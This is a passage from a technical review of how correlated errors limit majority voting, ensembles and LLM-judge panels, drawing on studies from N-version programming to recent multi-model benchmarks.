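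In a hard enough question set, most questions can behave like the harder 40 in the example. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on graduate-level science questions and found that voting over 64 samples lowered accuracy on most of the questions. Neither agreement among a few samples nor uncertainty in the token probabilities identified the questions where voting would help.

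In other cases, voting has almost no effect. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, mostly on answers given before any reasoning. On the GSM8K word problems, a single agent scored 34.3% and a group of five scored 34.1%. Across the tests, a calculation that treats runs on the same question as independent predicted the vote's accuracy to within 0.5 percentage points on average. The models mostly gave the same answer to a question on every run, whether right or wrong, so a vote could correct little.

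Correlated errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. In the same study, models gave rough estimates of physical and demographic quantities. About 87% of the squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from a bias that a model's runs shared on each question. Averaging those runs can remove only the other 13%, and in practice it reduced the typical error by about 6%.

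### Wrong answers that don't agree

List and Goodin's extension of Condorcet's theorem implies that a plurality vote can pick the right answer even if most votes are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a right answer that a model gives only 30% of the time can still win if the wrong answers are split among many alternatives.

A vote also needs fewer samples when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose each sample gives the right answer with probability u and the most common wrong answer with probability v. Over n samples, the right answer's expected lead is n(u − v), and the variance of that lead is n[u + v − (u − v)²]. The expected lead is the same whether the probabilities are 55% and 45% or 20% and 10%, but the variance is about 3.4 times as large in the first case, because every sample changes the lead. In the second case, most samples go to other answers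 and leave the lead unchanged, so the right answer needs only about a third as many samples to beat that rival reliably. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves a general version of this.

Records of which answers were right or wrong are not enough to predict the result of a plurality vote. If four of nine runs are right, they win when the five wrong runs split 2–2–1 and lose when all five agree. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates the range of results that such records allow. It recommends against guessing when the count of each answer is available, because a tester can then compute the accuracy of smaller votes exactly. The effective number of votes has the same limitation, because it is the same whether or not the wrong answers match.

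### What two labelled runs per question reveal

Measuring the difficulty of every question would take many runs. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows what a tester can learn from two runs per question on a set of yes-or-no questions with known answers.

The tester counts how often both runs are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. For the 100 questions above, the expected shares are 55%, 30% and 15%. The model's accuracy is 55% plus half of 30%, or 70%. The correlation is (0.55 − 0.7²)/0.21 = 0.29, as before, but the tester doesn't need to know which questions are hard.

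On a question that a run gets right with probability q, a vote of three is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. Two runs reveal the average of q, which is p, and the average of q², which is the share b of questions that both runs get right. They don't reveal the average of q³, but Liu derives the smallest and largest values it can have. The accuracy of three votes must then lie between

$$b+\frac{2(p-b)^2}{1-p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3b-\frac{2b^2}{p}$$

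In the example, the range is 70.0% to 78.6%, and the true value is 72.4%. The lower limit is above the accuracy of a single run exactly when pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones. Here they are exactly twice as common, so the results of two runs can't guarantee that adding a third, deciding vote will help. For a vote with unlimited runs, Liu's formulas give an even wider range in this example, from 40% to 100%.

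Liu applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to decide whether two questions were duplicates and whether a sentence answered a question. In two settings with highly random sampling, the method showed with 95% confidence that three votes would gain at least 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points. A third run on 1,024 questions in each setting showed actual gains of 3.22 and 4.65 points. For Qwen with little sampling randomness, the two runs disagreed on only about 0.6% of questions in one task, and the method ruled out a gain of more than 0.46 points.

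More randomness can make a model less accurate alone but more useful in a vote. When each model answered once, Phi-4-mini with highly random sampling scored 0.86 points below Llama with little randomness. After five votes each, Phi-4-mini scored 1.04 points higher. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, but the method works for any model whose runs are independent on each question.

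### An error floor for many models

Different models can be correlated in the same way as runs of one model, because they find the same questions hard. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate how much error remains when there are infinitely many such models. Their simplest version gives each model j a hidden score on each yes-or-no question:

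$$Z_j=\sqrt{\rho}\,U+\sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi_j$$

U is the same for all models and represents how easy the question is, while ξⱼ is specific to model j. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The *latent correlation* ρ is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen to make the overall error rate e. If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, then τ = Φ⁻¹(e). For an error rate of 30%, τ is about −0.52.

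Once U has a particular value u, the models err independently, each with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau-\sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

With infinitely many models, this is also the share that err. The majority is wrong when the share exceeds one half, which happens when τ − √ρ u is positive, or u is below τ/√ρ. The probability of such a hard question is

$$\text{error floor}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

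With an individual error rate of 30% and a latent correlation of 0.5, the error rate of a majority vote cannot fall below Φ(−0.52/0.71) = Φ(−0.74), or 22.9%. Even a vote among infinitely many models would remove less than a quarter of the errors that one model makes.

| Latent correlation | Floor if each model errs 30% of the time | Floor if each model errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9% | 0.003% |
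| 0.3 | 16.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.8 | 27.9% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 30% | 10% |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the votes can go below this floor. More votes measure the split more precisely, but Sasahara and colleagues point out that the split doesn't show which side is right. The majority answer is the best guess because easy questions are more common.

The formula for the floor uses the latent correlation between hidden scores, while the r in the formula for the effective number of votes is the correlation between right and wrong marks. With a latent correlation of 0.5 and an error rate of 30%, the marks have a correlation of only about 0.32. Using 0.32 in the formula for the floor would underestimate the remaining error.

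Turkmen and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to twelve language models' answers to medical questions, with a separate latent correlation for each pair of language models. The fitted model closely reproduced how often any given number of language models failed on the same question. This is a stronger test than matching the correlation between each pair's errors, which the fitting procedure does automatically.

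### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Even perfect knowledge of every pair's correlation doesn't determine how a group votes. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong half the time. Agents A and B err independently. Agent C could err in any of three ways:

| When agent C errs | Possible numbers of wrong agents | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of A and B errs | 0 or 2 | 75% | 0% |
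| Independently of A and B | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| When A and B are both right or both wrong | 1 or 3 | 25% | 25% |

In every row, each pair errs together on 25% of questions, as independence predicts, so all the correlations are zero and the effective number of votes is always three. Yet the majority can be wrong on a quarter or three quarters of the questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses the first and last rows to prove that no statistic based only on pairs of agents can determine the *co-failure rate* of a group of three or more. This rate is the share of questions on which every agent is wrong. The example also shows that a low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee a good vote, since the group whose agents are never all wrong together has the least accurate majority.

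### Questions that every model gets wrong

The co-failure rate β limits every method that selects one of the agents' answers. If all the answers are wrong, a majority vote, a weighted vote and even a perfect judge must fail, so the accuracy of any such method is at most 1 − β.

The same ceiling applies to repeated runs of one model. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time on average for three models, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was right, so no selection rule could have helped.

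Chen measured how often every model fails on the same question, using 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model failed on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 MATH-500 questions that they all answered. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any model gives one, could have gained at most 11.2 percentage points.

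The one-factor Gaussian model predicted a co-failure rate of only 2.1%, and a version with a separate latent correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. Chen warns that the prediction depends heavily on which correlation is used. With the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong marks, the one-factor model predicts 0.16%, which makes the observed rate 32 times the prediction instead of about 2.5 times. An earlier version of Chen's analysis made this mistake.

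Chen's explanation is that all the models fail on the same few questions. Suppose they all fail on 5% of questions, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models both fail on 8.8% of questions, and ten models all fail on 5.0%. Adding more models can't lower the rate below 5%. A Gaussian model fitted to the pairs predicts a rate that keeps falling towards zero, so its error grows with the size of the group. The MATH-500 results show this pattern, since the prediction was accurate for pairs but too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67 models. This could also explain why the Gaussian model worked well for Turkmen and colleagues, who had only twelve models.

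The evidence for the excess is thin. The model predicts about seven shared failures and Chen observed 17, a difference of about ten questions. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that can't read a correct answer, would also make every model seem to fail a question. The best model's score is also surprisingly low, given that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much older model, reached 86.4% on MATH-500 with seven votes in Yoa and colleagues' tests. Chen excluded "thinking" versions of the models, so the results may not apply to the reasoning models in use in late 2026.

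Other tests produced similar rates from even fewer events, except where the models could guess:

| Test | Models | Questions that every model failed | Co-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Hardest MATH problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| GPQA science, written answers | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

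For the programming test, Chen kept only problems whose published solution passed the grader, which makes faulty grading a less likely explanation. The last two rows use questions from the same set. When the answer options were removed, all 18 models failed on some questions that at least one of them had answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Five language models graded the written answers by majority vote. The co-failure rate fell to 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough and rose to 24.1% when all five had to approve.

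For every GPQA multiple-choice question, at least one model was right, although the best single model scored 84.6%. The absence of questions that every model missed is less encouraging than it looks, because 52 models guessing at random among four options would almost certainly produce at least one right answer to every question. A voting rule provides no way to identify which answer is the lucky guess.

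Systems that try to pick the right model for each question have also fallen well short of perfect selection. In a separate test with 15 models, the best one scored 92.3%, and perfect selection would have scored 96.7%. Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose a model for each question after reading a summary of every model's strengths. It chose the best overall model every time, so it did no better than using that model alone.

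The ceiling doesn't apply to methods that write a new answer. A model that reads several failed attempts may combine correct steps from different ones. Debate can also exceed the ceiling set by the first answers, because agents may revise them. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, at least one of 30 independent first answers was right on 54.4% of the GSM8K problems. After two rounds of revision, a group of five agents scored 61.9%.

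Exchanging ideas among many agents contributed little to that gain, since one peer helped almost as much as 29. The agents had first answered without reasoning, and revising gave them a chance to work through the problem. As in debate, agents that write new answers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can be extremely reliable when errors are close to independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models working alone had rarely managed more than five or six disks.

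The MAKER system gives each move to a new agent, a fresh run of GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The agent replies with the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next agent. For each move, the program collects votes until one reply has at least three more than any other.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree, a required lead of k votes selects the right reply with probability

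$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each vote is wrong once in a thousand times, a run of a million moves without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of two votes would give the run a 35% chance of having no errors, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The actual run had no errors, and most moves needed only the first three votes.

These calculations assume that errors on a given move are independent and that no move is much harder than the others. Several features of the system helped to bring this about:

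- **Small steps.** Every agent applies the same explicit strategy to one position, so most moves are about equally easy. Error rates stayed stable as the number of disks grew.
- **No shared history.** An agent doesn't see the earlier agents' reasoning, so it can't continue a confused line of thought.
- **Discarded replies.** The program rejects any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

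Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it got none wrong both times. This rules out strong correlation but not a few unusually difficult moves, which did appear in the full run. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when the program accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding long or badly formatted replies lowered that number, and this reduction mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

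One move still took 18 rounds of voting to settle. If the model had been right only 40% of the time on that move and had given the same wrong reply every other time, requiring a three-vote lead would have selected the wrong reply 77% of the time and ruined the whole solution. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to avoid errors that one wording triggers. The agents never voted on the strategy itself, and if it had been wrong, they would all have made the same mistake by following it.

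## Evidence that different models make the same mistakes

Engineers questioned whether separately written programs fail independently long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, every version runs on the same input, and the system accepts the majority output. This improves reliability only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs.

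### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

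Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations more than independence predicts. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. Several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them.

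About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving the misconceptions behind.

The experiment covers one small program, and most of the programmers who wrote versions of it had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had not concluded that the method is useless, only that it may be less reliable than independence predicts. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, adds that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low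 failure rates that life-critical software requires.

The question matters again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many versions from one specification.

### How often wrong answers coincide

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in more than 350 language models. They used published answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. For each pair of models, they took only the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

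| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random rates differ because HELM's questions have four options and most of Hugging Face's have ten. Almost every pair of models was above the random rate.

A regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair of models contributes to their agreement on wrong answers, with the other characteristics held constant. Sharing a developer went with 6.6 percentage points more agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more on HELM. Sharing a base architecture went with 7.6 points more on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 5.0 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.6 points higher on HELM. Together, these characteristics explain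 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and counted the difference as the model's error. The errors of models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably exaggerates the models' shared mistakes, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. If the human was two points too harsh on a résumé, two perfect models would both appear two points too generous.

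Forecasting errors can be correlated even when the forecasters have made no mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, where the error is the forecast minus the outcome. By this measure, even ideal forecasters would have highly correlated errors on unpredictable events. For example, if two forecasters both correctly give a coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, both forecasts are 50 points too low.

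### What correlation does to job applicants

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of the applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used various language models instead, around 20% got none, about as many as if only five or six firms had ranked at random. Some of these shared rejections are legitimate, since good models should all reject résumés that are a poor fit for the job.

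A second simulation limited each firm to one hire. The applicants with the highest human ratings were least likely to find a job when all firms used the same model. They did best when each firm used one of the latest models from five companies, even though these models were more correlated with each other than randomly selected models were. The models' individual accuracy evidently mattered more than the lost diversity.

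When firms shared a model, applicants who received offers tended to receive several and could take the job they liked best. But applying to more firms helped less, because each additional application got the same evaluation. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model.

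### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort grading. A language model that grades answers without a key tends to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of questions and the model it grades is right on 60%. Both are wrong on 18% of questions, and on 70% of those they give the same wrong answer. If the judge accepts only the answers that match its own, it accepts the 58% that both get right and another 12.6% where both make the same mistake. The model then scores 70.6% instead of 60%.

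When Kim and colleagues used each judge model's own answers as the answer key in this way, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends beyond a judge's own family. They measure the similarity of two models with a score called *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA):

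$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the two models agree, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If two independent models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, they will both be right on 49% and give the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so their expected agreement is 52%. If two models with those accuracies agree on 76%, their score is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Where a model's probabilities for the options are available, CAPA uses them in place of its single choice, so two models that divide their probability almost evenly between the same options count as similar even if their choices differ.

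Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it. Accurate models deserve higher scores and are also more similar to good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Similarity and score still correlated at between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

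Choosing a judge from another company is therefore not enough to avoid favouritism. Goel and colleagues note that they have shown only a correlation. Testing whether similarity causes favouritism would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. The nine judges, from seven model families, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, MNLI, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

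The nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes by the formula for effective votes. To measure the effect, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each answer, separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then simulated the nine judges voting independently at those rates.

| Test | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if votes were independent | Effective votes |
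|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better of two explanations) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench (choosing the better of two responses) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, an error rate of 9.1% compared with about 0.02% if the votes were independent. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

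The simulation accounts for an item's difficulty only through how much people disagree about it. An item that people find easy may still be hard for every model, and the simulation treats the resulting errors as avoidable. The 22-point shortfall on MNLI therefore includes both shared blind spots and difficulty that human disagreement doesn't reveal. Both have the same effect on someone relying on the vote.

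People's errors were much less correlated than the models'. By Kohli's estimate, ten human votes were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. This implies correlations between 0.08 and 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key is their own majority view. If most people share a misconception, it becomes the right answer, and a model that avoids it is marked wrong.

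### The best judge or the average one?

These results seem to contradict Verga and colleagues, who found that a panel of smaller models beat a single large judge. Kohli attributes the discrepancy to the two papers using different comparisons. A panel easily beats an average judge because it cancels out individual quirks, but when errors are highly correlated, it may not beat the best judge.

A panel is a reasonable choice for someone who can't test the judges first. In Kohli's tests, the nine judges were right on 67.5% of the MNLI items on average, while the panel was right on 72.0%, which is 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random. The best judge also differed between tests. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI.

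The same is true of the fifteen models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which include the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model but almost ten points above the average model's 74.6%.

In that benchmark, the vote failed because models made the same mistake, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is not directly comparable with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, because the benchmark gives no chance rate. For example, if 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, a question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

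### Flawed questions

Models can also give the same "wrong" answer because the question or its answer key is faulty, and such failures reveal little about the models' blind spots. The Colombian researchers examined the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two referred to a resolution the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a contested legal doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

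Flawed questions can't account for most of the errors, though. On 27 of the 305 questions, three or fewer models matched the answer key. Even if all 27 were flawed, they would account for only about 30% of the wrong answers. The rest were on questions that at least four models got right.

Ambiguity is a more serious concern in Kohli's tests, since a third of the items were chosen from those that people disagreed on most. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that label was correct for only 16.5% of items. The models may understand the word differently from the annotators, in which case they share a convention more than a failure of reasoning. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers,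 they were worth even fewer than on MNLI.

### Tempting options

On a multiple-choice test, all models choose from the same few wrong answers, and some are more attractive than others. The random rate of 33% for HELM is correct only if all three wrong options are equally attractive. If one of them draws 75% of the wrong answers and the others 12.5% each, two models that both err will pick the same wrong option 59% of the time even if they choose independently, close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. CAPA also treats wrong options as equally attractive, so a tempting wrong option raises CAPA scores too.

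This objection changes the explanation for the shared errors, but not their effect on a vote. If most models choose the same wrong option, it wins whether they share a hidden flaw or the test writer made that option tempting. The objection matters more for tasks without fixed options, where wrong answers can vary more.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* covers 38 models from 20 providers and ten tests. It accounts for the possibility that two models choose the same wrong answer because that answer is tempting. For each pair, it uses the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, then compares the pair's agreement with that estimate. Pairs that agreed more than estimated also tended to write alike on unrelated prompts. For example, GPT-4o-mini and Granite 4.1 built their jokes on the same pun about peanuts.

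To measure how similarly two models write, the study compresses their responses together and checks how much space this saves, adjusting for length and the characters used. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten tests. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Tempting wrong options can't easily explain why some pairs of models share more mistakes than others, because those options affect all models.

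Models can also prefer certain answer letters regardless of what the options contain. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tend to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular letters. The pattern stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one very small model, Llama 3.2-1B. Ali found little other structure, which is evidence against the idea that groups of models lack particular areas of knowledge. This doesn't rule out blind spots common to all 24 models, because a question that every model fails can't reveal differences between them.

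*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, accounting for each model's tendency to pick certain answer letters. On six questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, their average confidence scores were 0.84–0.93 for GPT-4.1 and 0.70–0.87 for Claude, so weighting votes by confidence would not have removed these errors. This is only weak evidence, because there were few questions and some may be flawed.

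Evidence from tasks without multiple-choice answers is scarcer. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tests models on everyday calculations, and their main errors are in rounding and arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash differed more from the others than most models did, but its correlations with most of them were about 0.38 to 0.54. Knight and Leveson's programmers also had no set answers to choose from.

### Shared training text

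The most common explanation for shared mistakes is that companies train their models on much of the same web text. A false claim that appears on many websites could then cause all of those models to make the same mistake.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four families about the features of 300 writing systems. Across 12,000 answers, the models over- and underestimated the same features by similar amounts. The study attributes this to the web text they were all trained on. That is plausible, but the study infers it from the similarity itself, and similar training methods could have the same effect.

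Controlled experiments exist for smaller systems. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that programs that make decisions about people turned down the same individuals more consistently when they shared training data. Building different programs on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the developers adapted it. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), different kinds of models trained on the same data always had positively correlated errors, on tasks such as predicting house prices and classifying images. This is weaker evidence that shared data causes shared errors, because some houses are hard to price whatever data a model learns from.

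An older experiment with language models suggests the opposite. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the order in which models learn rules of grammar. To isolate the effect of the text, it trained three additional small GPT-2 models on web pages, film subtitles and news. The choice of text mattered less as training continued, and it explained the similarity between models "only very partially". Grammar may be a special case, since any large body of English teaches the same rules, whereas a factual error can be common in one collection and absent from another.

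Shared training data can thus make models' errors more alike, but these experiments don't show how much of the error correlation between today's large models it causes. Measuring this would require training two large models on separate texts and comparing their errors.

### Copied and distilled models

A model can inherit another model's mistakes if its developer starts from that model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or trains it on that model's answers, which is called *distillation*. The evidence is direct for models known to share an origin. For example, Llama 3.2-90B Vision builds on the text model Llama 3.1-70B, and on HELM the two gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both missed.

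Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, or some 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them. The researchers know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Models developed independently would be very unlikely to match this closely, so one may derive from the other, or both from a third. A mix-up in the leaderboard's data could also explain the match.

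Copying can't be the whole explanation, since each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, so most of the correlation remains when the families differ. Undisclosed distillation between rival companies could contribute, but none of these studies tests for it.

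### Similar post-training

After a model has learned from text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If developers use similar methods and human raters at this stage, their models may acquire the same habits.

The evidence that post-training makes models' errors more similar is indirect. In an analysis they describe as preliminary, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models rises with accuracy, and that the rise is stronger among models trained to follow instructions. These models also differ from untuned ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. A clean test would measure the correlation between two different base models' errors before and after both receive the same post-training.

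### Convergence with skill

The best-documented pattern is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this in all three of their datasets. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

On the Colombian benchmark, the strongest models from different companies clustered together, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence of shared mistakes because the clustering counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so accurate models would have clustered together even if their mistakes were unrelated.

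Models' errors may become more alike as the models improve because better training removes one-off slips first and leaves the misconceptions common to all of them, as Knight and Leveson suggested happens with programs. If so, the share of errors that models have in common rises even while the total number of shared errors falls.

Faulty answer keys can produce the same trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of four-option questions, and two models both give the correct answer on those questions. On all other questions, the models err independently and choose wrong options at random.

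| Error rate on the sound questions | Both marked wrong | Same answer when both marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.6% of questions | 54% |
| 5% | 4.2% of questions | 96% |

The better models appear to share almost all their mistakes, although they have no misconception in common. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend. However, this check doesn't rule out faulty answer keys. Experts would have to recheck the questions that strong models get wrong in the same way to distinguish real convergence from faulty keys.

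## Detecting and reducing shared errors

Measuring shared errors normally requires questions with known answers, which a panel of agents in daily use rarely has. Disagreement among the agents can prompt someone to check the answer, but nothing prompts a check when they all accept the same false claim.

### A test with opposite claims

Gorbett and colleagues study the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims as true or false. The rate of false agreement is the share of false claims that both accept:

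$$FA=p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between these errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, they both accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, they both accept 2.5%. This share can't exceed 5%, because the stricter model accepts no more than that. Disagreement exposes 90% of the stricter model's errors if the errors are independent, but none if the share reaches 5%.

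Computing these rates requires labels, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove a minimum without them. They pair each claim with its opposite. For example, the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 is paired with the claim that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

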